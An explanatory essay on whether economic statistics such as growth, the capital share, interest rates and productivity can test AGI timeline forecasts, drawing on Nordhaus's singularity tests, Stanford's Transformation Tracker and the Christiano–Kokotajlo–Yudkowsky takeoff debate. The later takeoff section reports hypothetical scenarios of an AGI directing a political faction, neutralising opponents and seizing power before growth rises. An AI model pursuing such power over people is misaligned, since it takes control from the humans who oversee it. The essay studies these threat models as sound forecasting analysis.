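# Economic indicators as tests of AGI timeline forecasts

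## What the forecasts say and how an indicator can test them

Economic indicators are statistics, such as output growth, interest rates and employment, that economists use to judge how an economy is doing and where it is heading. People who forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at virtually all cognitive work, now also use these statistics to judge how soon it might arrive. If AGI were a few years away, investors and companies might already be behaving unusually, which would show up in interest rates, share prices or spending on data centres. Unusual figures might therefore support an early date, and ordinary ones might count against it. People make both arguments, often from the same data. The strength of either argument depends partly on the indicator and partly on the forecast, because forecasters mean different things by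 AGI.

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which some defined milestone arrives. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The milestone may be a capability, as with AGI, or an economic effect, as with transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Writers often take this to mean roughly a tenfold rise in the growth rate. World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years; at 30% a year it would double in under three. AGI could exist for a while without any such change, for instance if computing power were scarce or if firms and regulators moved slowly. AI short of AGI might also cause the change by automating enough of scientific research. An unchanged growth rate is therefore good evidence that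 transformative AI has not arrived, but weaker evidence about AGI.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. This is a stricter form of AGI because it compares AI with top experts rather than skilled workers.

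These dates are recent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead were still mainly forecasting a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group's August update changed little. The November dates drew on many kinds of evidence, but the biggest single influence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

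Some people take that estimate seriously but don't go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Lifland as moving his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the whole picture. He cites internal data on the work AI does at OpenAI and Google, and finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark trend predicts. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. Naam and METR looked at different companies, and Naam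 measured the length of tasks while METR measured the pace of research, so both could be right about what they measured.

Later dates come from Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of anyone who registers. In August 2025 the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. The median had moved to September 2032 by March 2026 and to October 2032 by late July. To count, a single unified software system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, who may exchange text, images and audio files with it. Manifold runs a prediction market on the same question with the same criteria, and its figure is 2036. Part of the gap may arise because Manifold displays an expected date, which is an average, and a few forecasts of the distant future make an average much later but barely change a median.

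Metaculus also has a less demanding question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its median forecast in July 2025 was May 2027, about 22 months ahead. In April 2026 the median was April 2028, 24 months ahead, and in late July Metaculus' question list showed August 2028, 25 months ahead. The forecast date has moved back slightly faster than time has passed, during a year in which the AI Futures Project moved its own dates much closer. Some of that shift may come from the detailed resolution criteria of a question that opened in January 2020. A pooled forecast can drift for such reasons without anyone changing their mind about AI.

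Medians also make the disagreement look sharper than it is. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast for general AI had a median of 2032, but its middle half ran from November 2027 to December 2041. The crowd therefore gave a one-in-four chance to a date before November 2027. An arrival that early would be unexpected on this forecast but would not come close to refuting it.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored different groups' forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Benjamin Todd counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. These results are a modest reason to move the late dates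 earlier. Eighteen months of benchmark scores and products test whether someone judged the recent pace correctly, but not how much further there is to go. Somebody who expects a serious obstacle in 2030 could have a perfect record so far.

### What a forecast must imply before anything can test it

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. The November forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had decided in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast what would happen if things went as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their documentation implied. If governments halted the largest training runs in mid-2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, that would not count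 against the November forecast. Nor would a fall in data-centre spending caused by the halt. The Metaculus question on general AI is only about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system, so for its forecasters a political slowdown is one of the ways AGI could come late.

A forecast also needs to predict something before its final date, so that observers can test it without waiting until then. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 partly because Anthropic made no predictions about the steps along the way. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction so that events could prove it true or false, and describes what would have to happen beforehand for it to be likely.

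The steps from a forecast to an indicator differ by milestone. A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 implies a lot about how fast work goes inside an AI company in 2026, but very little about national employment that year. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could do all white-collar work, but a forecast of its arrival leaves open how many firms will have bought it. Only transformative AI includes the economic growth rate in its definition.

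### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists who study recessions sort their statistics by timing. A leading indicator moves before a recession begins, as permits for new houses tend to do when they fall. A coincident indicator, such as industrial production, moves with the recession. A lagging indicator, such as the average length of unemployment, moves afterwards. This average lags because people who lose their jobs in a downturn need time to become long-term unemployed.

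Whether an indicator is leading, coincident or lagging can depend on the event being forecast. Growth in national output is more or less by definition coincident with transformative AI, but it probably lags AGI by however long firms take to adopt it. Interest rates could lead both events, but only if investors see AGI coming and act on it.

Leading indicators are also harder to validate for AGI than for recessions. Economists know that housing permits are a leading indicator because they have observed many recessions. No one has observed the arrival of AGI, so calling a statistic a leading indicator of it is a theoretical claim, and the theory may be wrong in a way that no past data would reveal.

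### How much a reading should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A forecaster who gives AGI within five years a 30% chance has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

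The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is not near. A ratio of one leaves the forecast unchanged, and the further the ratio is from one, in either direction, the more the forecast changes.

Suppose that indicator A has a 60% chance of appearing if AGI is within five years and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing A raises the odds of AGI within five years from 0.43 to 1.29, and the probability from 30% to 56%. Not seeing A is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so the odds fall to 0.21 and the probability to 18%.

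Indicator B has a 6% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 2% chance if it is not. The ratio is again 3, so seeing B also raises the forecast from 30% to 56%. But the ratio for its absence is 94% divided by 98%, which is close to 1, so the forecast falls only to 29% if B doesn't appear. An indicator can therefore be strong evidence when it appears and almost no evidence when it does not. Someone who says "if AGI were near we would be seeing B, and we aren't" is mistaken, because B would probably be absent even if AGI were near.

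Before looking, the forecaster should expect A to appear about 32% of the time and B about 3% of the time. For both A and B, the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, is exactly 30%. This average always equals the current forecast, so nobody can reasonably expect next year's data to raise their forecast on balance. A forecaster who does expect that should raise the forecast now.

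Three things complicate this calculation in practice. First, "AGI is not near" covers many futures, including one where AGI comes in six years, and the economy six years before AGI presumably looks much like the economy five years before it. That pushes the two probabilities together and the ratio towards one. Second, measurement error also pushes the ratio towards one. If a survey gives a false alarm one time in ten when AGI is far off, its ratio cannot exceed ten, however reliably it responds when AGI is near. Third, ratios can be multiplied only when the indicators are independent given whether AGI is near. Two such indicators with a ratio of 3 each would take the forecast from 30% to 79%, but if the second merely repeats the first, the forecast rises only to 56%. AI company revenue, chip purchases and technology share prices have obvious causes in common, so a forecaster who multiplies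 their ratios as if they were independent will end up far too confident.

The November update from the AI Futures Project includes a calculation of this kind. The group's model generates many possible paths of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the paths on which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, their reading of METR's estimate. On those paths, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because paths that fit both figures tend to accelerate less steeply.

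How to interpret the speed-up depends on the model, though. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November. Progress may really be on one of the model's rare fast paths. The model may instead be wrong about how speed-ups relate to milestones, and the group lists several hypotheses of this sort without settling on one. Or the estimate of the speed-up may be too high. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the same report would have been at a company where AI was helping less, and an outsider can't easily estimate that.

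### Three questions for every indicator

One question to ask about each indicator is whether it must move before AGI arrives. If AGI is very unlikely to arrive before the indicator moves, a flat reading is serious evidence against an early date. But when AGI could easily arrive first, forecasters would expect a flat reading whether their dates are early or late. For example, someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and someone who expects AGI in 2050 might both have predicted ordinary output growth for 2026, in which case ordinary growth would not favour either forecast.

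How strongly an indicator's movement supports a forecast of near-term AGI depends on what else could cause it. Real interest rates also rise with government borrowing, and share prices rise in bubbles. The more other causes there are, and the more common they are, the more likely the indicator is to move even if AGI is distant.

The third question is how quickly a change can be told from noise, and an indicator that does well on the other two can still fail on this one. A quarterly growth series might typically stray two percentage points from its average for reasons unrelated to AI, with each quarter independent of the last. If AI adds half a point to growth, it takes 64 quarters, or sixteen years, of averaging for the increase to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. If AI adds five points, one quarter is enough. Slow official statistics could therefore show an explosion in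 growth almost at once but fail to show the gradual run-up for more than a decade, and for a forecast of 2027, only the run-up could have served as a warning.

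## Growth, the capital share and other national statistics

If AI transforms the economy, other national statistics should change along with growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics should change and in which direction, and checked them against American data. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year, a little below the usual threshold for transformative AI.

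### Nordhaus's model

The model's two inputs are labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, which means computers, software and anything else that improves as fast as they do. The result depends on how easily firms can substitute one for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

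If the elasticity is below one, the economy resembles a hospital that needs a nurse for every few patients, even when software is almost free. As software gets cheaper, the hospital spends a shrinking share of its budget on it, but it can't treat more patients without hiring more nurses. In such an economy, growth in output per person eventually falls to zero, however much computers improve. If the elasticity is above one, firms respond to cheaper software by moving so much work to it that it takes a growing share of their budgets. If the elasticity is exactly one, software's share of budgets stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate.

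With a constant elasticity σ, output Y depends on the quantity of capital K, its quality A and the amount of labour L:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and a is a constant

If markets are competitive, each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. It follows that

capital's share ÷ labour's share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (AK ÷ L)^ρ

When σ is above one, ρ is positive, so this ratio rises without limit as capital improves and accumulates. Capital's share of income tends to 100%, and output becomes nearly proportional to AK because labour no longer limits it. If people invest a fixed fraction of output in new machines, and each machine produces more every year because A keeps rising, the stock of machines grows by a larger percentage every year. Growth therefore accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate.

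Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the top of his chart's scale after about 70 years. It takes this long because an elasticity of 1.25 makes ρ equal to 0.2, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises only with the fifth root of AK/L. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, that ratio must rise sixfold, so AK/L must rise by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. At 10% a year, improvement alone would take 94 years to achieve this, but the capital stock also grows, which shortens the time.

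Wages do not collapse in this simulation, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous output. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) reach a related result for much less extreme cases. They prove that a competitive economy with constant returns to scale has a labour share at which wages are highest, and that this share depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, further automation lowers labour's share and raises wages. Rising wages are therefore no evidence against an approaching transformation, and workers can do well while labour's share falls.

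Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could make growth accelerate by spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose production improves fastest. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even in the extreme case, a shift toward them could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

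### The six tests

The model gives a list of things to look for. Nordhaus's results, mostly on data up to about 2014, were these:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | When growth might pass 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one | – |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | – |
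| Rising capital share of income | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | – |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss, visible in industries outside information technology | Negative | – |

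In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%, so Nordhaus estimated the dates by extrapolating the US trend in that share to 80%.

Nordhaus (2021) published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* with nearly the same results, and still concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the published tests. Productivity growth was slowing, and capital was falling slowly relative to output. The capital share and the information share were both rising, but at rates that would take about a century to meet the tests. The summary also lists two negative signs that are not in the table: prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

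The economist Robin Hanson concluded that the model had failed. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he counts four of its six predictions as having the wrong sign. Separately, he says the best estimates put the elasticity below one, which is less favorable to the model than Nordhaus's reading of "ambiguous". The two predictions that matched implied a wait of a century or more. Hanson adds that this is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asks whether anyone can produce a simple and concrete one that fits the data better.

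That caveat matters a lot for AGI forecasts. In Nordhaus's model, computers get steadily cheaper but the elasticity, which measures how easily they can replace workers, never changes, whereas AGI would change it. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft's pilots, where going from two to one doubles labour productivity and going from one to none raises it without limit. Estimates from decades in which machines could not do most jobs are weak evidence about what happens once they can. Somebody who expected AGI in 2027 could have predicted every result in the table, since none of them depends on AI that did not yet exist. The results do count against the older idea that faster computers were already pushing the economy into explosive growth.

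One commenter in the forum discussion nevertheless took the tests as real evidence against an early singularity. Based only on outside-view economic arguments like these, the commenter would have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still have given a meaningful probability to a much earlier date. The discussion also includes the objection that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model of technological change that relied on very strong assumptions.

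### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would become a running scoreboard. In June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, launched one called the Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the method. The Lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so the tracker should mostly show a transformation that is already under way.

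The Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the information share of capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It dropped unmeasured productivity growth for a similar reason, though it plans to add its own measure later.

The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because nobody can be sure which way it should move. Data centres might multiply before they automate much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's equations support the Lab here. Once output is proportional to AK, output per machine rises as fast as A, so the ratio of machines to output must fall. Only a quality-adjusted measure of capital avoids this, and such adjustments are hard to get right for computers.

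The additions include output growth, labour productivity, energy use, electricity generation and the ten-year real interest rate, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and so see less reason to save. The most unusual addition is what the Lab calls the network-adjusted private capital share, which measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. For example, a computer maker might pay 20 cents of each dollar to its workers, 30 cents to its owners and 50 cents to suppliers. If the suppliers buy nothing from anyone else and pay 60% of their income to workers and 40% to owners, then owners receive 30 cents from the computer maker and 20 cents from the suppliers, so the share is 50%.

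A share of 100% would mean that no paid labour went into any stage of production, including making the parts and the machines that made the parts. This could happen in one industry while most of the economy still ran on human work, so an industry's share might give an earlier warning than the national capital share. Unusually high profits at chip companies would also raise the share, so it isn't a pure measure of automation. Even so, the share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below a peak from earlier this century.

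On 1 July 2026 the tracker had two strong readings, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory:

| Indicator | Reading | Lab's comment in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, within its historical range |
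| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to early-2000s levels |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic, rising |
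| Software and R&D as a share of private non-residential fixed assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slight uptick |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in this. Its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the count for May as two strong, three mild and seven neutral. July has one more mild reading because the real interest rate was reclassified from neutral to mild. The version of the tracker published in June classed it as neutral, with exactly the same comment about elevated rates that accompanied the mild reading in July. A small movement across a cut-off can therefore change the headline count, and it would be a mistake to treat the extra mild reading as news.

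### What counts as strong evidence

The Lab assigns the categories by comparing real data with simulations based on the earlier trend. Because a percentage cannot go above 100, it first converts each share s to ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which can take any value. It then fits a straight-line trend to each series, usually over 1997–2019, and allows deviations from the line to persist from one period to the next, as they do in real economic data. Next it simulates thousands of possible values for the years after 2019, allowing for error in the fitted trend. The evidence is strong if the one-year average of the real data is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages, mild if it is from the 80th percentile up to the 95th, and contradictory if it is at or below the 20th.

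The Lab centres its simulations on the trend's 2010 level, held flat, instead of extending the old trend to 2026. The tracker therefore compares today's economy with one in which the series stopped rising or falling sixteen years ago. The Lab chose this partly because it wants to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. It also wanted a series that had been falling to climb back to a higher level before it counted.

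A series that was rising steadily before 2019 can therefore reach "strong" if its old trend continues, and both series with strong readings were already rising in this way. According to Nordhaus, the capital share had been climbing by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would now be more than seven points above its 2010 level. Suppose the chance of a strong reading is 95% if AGI is within five years and 90% if it isn't, because the old trend would probably have continued anyway. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and someone who gave AGI within five years a 30% chance should move to 31%.

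A steeper trend would be much more interesting, and the official figures allow a rough check for one. Nordhaus's extrapolation has the capital share rising by 0.47 points a year to reach 80% in 2100, which implies about 45.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Workers received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in that quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The remaining 47.0% is about 1.4 points above the extrapolation. At the same rate of increase, it would reach 80% in about 2097, three years before Nordhaus's date and well within his own margin of twenty years.

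The record low is real, but it is easy to read too much into it. Nordhaus counts all income except labour compensation as capital income, so his capital share includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, and he suspected that it overstated the true rise. Revisions are also large compared with the trend. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the US agency that compiles these figures, put the second-quarter labour share at 52.8%, then the lowest on record. For 53.0% to be a record low two months later, the agency must have revised the second-quarter figure up by at least 0.2 points, about as much as the trend moves in five months.

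Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment can rise for temporary reasons. The share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to its level in the early 2000s, when AGI was not imminent. The present rise may well come from AI spending, but such spending does not show that AGI is near.

With twelve series, some strong readings could arise by chance. If the series were independent and none had changed since 2010, each would still have a 5% chance of a strong reading. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, and the chance of at least two would be 12%. Six of the twelve readings are mild or strong, and chance would produce six or more only about 2% of the time if no series had changed. But the two strong series plainly did change. Of the other ten, four are at or above the 80th percentile, and chance would produce at least four about 12% of the time.

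Even that figure assumes that the series are independent, which they clearly are not. Output growth and labour productivity growth are calculated from mostly the same data, two of the information-capital measures include the same stock of software, and electricity is part of energy use. When series move together, their false alarms tend to occur together, so four mild readings may be only one or two separate pieces of evidence. The six neutral readings overlap in the same way.

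### How long a change in productivity takes to show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Output grew at a rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%. An automating economy might look like this, with output rising while hours barely change, but quarterly rates vary too much for one quarter to be strong evidence. In March the Bureau estimated the rate for the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, and by the second quarter of 2026 the rate had fallen to 2.1%.

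Productivity growth is steadier over longer periods. In the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, output 2.3% and hours 0.2%, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's report on the same release. Productivity grew 2.0% in 2023, according to CME Group, and, after revisions, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

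Transformative AI has not begun to show in the American economy. Output grew by 2.3%, and growth anywhere near 20 or 30% a year would be unmistakable. The rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% is harder to interpret, since it could be the start of an acceleration or just noise.

A standard formula gives the number of years of data that it takes to tell:

years = [(1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation ÷ change in growth]²

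The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and the years are independent, telling 3% growth from 2% takes about 14 years. For a jump of 10 points, the formula gives about seven weeks, so in practice an observer would detect it from the first annual figure, within a year or so.

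The official averages differ by 0.7 points, and detecting a change of that size would take about 28 years, or nearly 13 if the standard deviation were only 1.0. The present cycle has lasted less than seven years. With a standard deviation of 1.5, chance alone would produce an average at least this far above 1.5% about 11% of the time, or 17% after allowing for chance in the previous cycle's average as well. The pickup is suggestive, but these averages are not yet enough to show that the underlying rate has changed.

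The choice of starting date can make the change look bigger. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, starts from the beginning of 2023, when productivity began to accelerate, and finds growth of 2.7% a year up to the third quarter of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes the recent growth as the reversal of a slump, because a surge in hiring during 2022 had pushed output per hour down. A series that starts at the bottom of a slump will grow quickly for a while with or without AI, so the acceleration may not be due to AI even though it began soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Nordhaus had warned that faster productivity growth, though a central prediction of his model, was a poor way to diagnose a singularity because it has many other possible causes.

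Revisions add an error that the formula leaves out. In March the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for much of 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. This revision and the growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 raised the average for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. The tracker's rules may also help explain why it still classes labour productivity as neutral. If productivity growth was trending down before 2019, the Lab compares current growth with its higher 2010 level, so a partial recovery doesn't count.

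All these waiting times assume that growth steps up once and stays there, but the effect of an approaching transformation would more likely build up. Suppose AI adds 0.25 points to productivity growth in the first year and its contribution then doubles every year. With the same standard deviation of 1.5, a test designed for exactly this pattern would have slightly under a 50% chance of detecting it by the end of the fourth year, when AI was adding two points, and more than an 80% chance by the end of the fifth, when it was adding four. Growth would pass 30% in the eighth year, about three years after the test would probably have detected the pattern. AGI itself might arrive before the test detected anything, because firms could be slow to adopt it. If AI's contribution grew fivefold every year instead, the test would probably detect it in the third year, and growth would pass 30% in the fourth.

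## Whether AGI could arrive before national statistics change

Growth figures can be an early sign of AGI only if AI raises output for some years before AGI arrives. AI researchers disagree about whether it will, and what the ordinary growth figures of 2026 imply about when AGI will arrive depends largely on who is right.

### Christiano's doubling test

The best-known argument that growth will come early is in *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He predicted that as AI went from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so anyone reading the statistics would have plenty of notice before growth reached 100%. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but AI Impacts, a research project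 on the future of AI, uses a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years.

Christiano reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before AGI itself, because the worse version is easier to build. He expected it to be nearly as useful. AI too weak to make output grow by 100% a year might still make it grow by 50%, and he thought this weaker AI would probably arrive years earlier. He accepted that firms are slow to deploy current AI, but expected them to deploy more powerful AI faster.

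Whether the four-year doubling comes first depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows. A commenter on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* works through the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1% to 100% of human output, so total output nearly doubled, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling.

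The same method works for other growth rates. If human output is constant and AI output is multiplied by r every year, where r is more than two, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals 1 ÷ (r − 2) of human output:

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling, as a share of human output | Rise in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
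| 2.5 times | 200% | 185% |
| 3 times | 100% | 98% |
| 4 times | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Christiano's prediction therefore fails if AI output grows much faster than threefold a year. If it grew tenfold a year, AI would add about one percentage point to output in one year, eleven the next and a hundred the year after. National statisticians would publish the eleven-point figure after the one-year doubling had begun. The post's author found it hard to imagine AI progress showing up in GDP well before AI became superintelligent.

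The doubling test is also limited as a check on timeline forecasts because it doesn't mention AGI. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2027, output doubles between 2028 and 2031 while companies build enough chips to run it, and output then doubles again in 2033. Christiano's prediction would be correct, but growth would have given no warning of AGI. Someone who wants to use growth as a warning also needs to accept the reasoning behind the test, which is that AI weaker than AGI will raise growth a lot.

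### Kokotajlo's and Yudkowsky's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, argued against using economic growth to forecast AI timelines in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He wants to forecast the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen when a company deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier. AI capabilities would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but each may depend on different capabilities and follow them after a different delay, so he sees no reason to expect the two together. In his view, using economic output to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

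He gives several reasons the point of no return could come before national statistics change. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could direct a political faction, but it would be too expensive to replace office workers. Accelerating the world economy also requires designing and testing products and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market. In one scenario, companies invent the technology for faster growth several years before powerful AGI but are still installing it when AGI arrives, so annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%.

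In another scenario, a government and a technology company build an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though the point of no return had passed before growth rose.

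Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. This shows that power can shift enormously without a rise in world growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, since epidemics contributed heavily to the conquest of the Americas and the conquerors were not selling a product that could have raised output everywhere. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and later wrote that he took an objection to it from Christiano seriously.

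In 2020 he claimed only that the order was uncertain, but in a later review of the post he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first. He had discussed the post with Christiano, who still expected output to accelerate first, partly because AI would shorten product development so much that firms could use each generation of systems before a substantially better one existed. They disagree mainly about whether the economy can put a new system to use faster than AI companies can replace it.

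Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a more extreme position when he debated Christiano in September 2021. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, partly because he thought regulation would keep AI from speeding up growth. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay, so a faster designer would change little. Laws that forbid people to build houses would also forbid AIs to build them. In another of his examples, a company has an AI that can drive a car perfectly, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it for sale.

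His other reason was that some technologies do almost nothing until they cross a threshold. The chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzee brains share most of the biology of human brains, yet chimpanzees have far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI useful at every stage. He also thought it unlikely that every country would obstruct factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors.

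*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* also makes the argument from regulation, raising the possibility that governments keep strong AI tools out of housing and medicine. This argument explains flat output in those industries better than flat output worldwide. If a country with a sixth of world output let AI into its factories and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world output would grow by 7.5%. Yudkowsky's threshold is a better reason to expect no change in the statistics before AGI, because it does not depend on every government making the same choice, but nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold.

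### Adoption that takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect statistics to look ordinary, but because they think AI will be an ordinary technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Companies have to turn AI methods into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations have to change their procedures and rules. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen. In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many steps would still separate AI's capabilities from their impact even if AI systems improved themselves.

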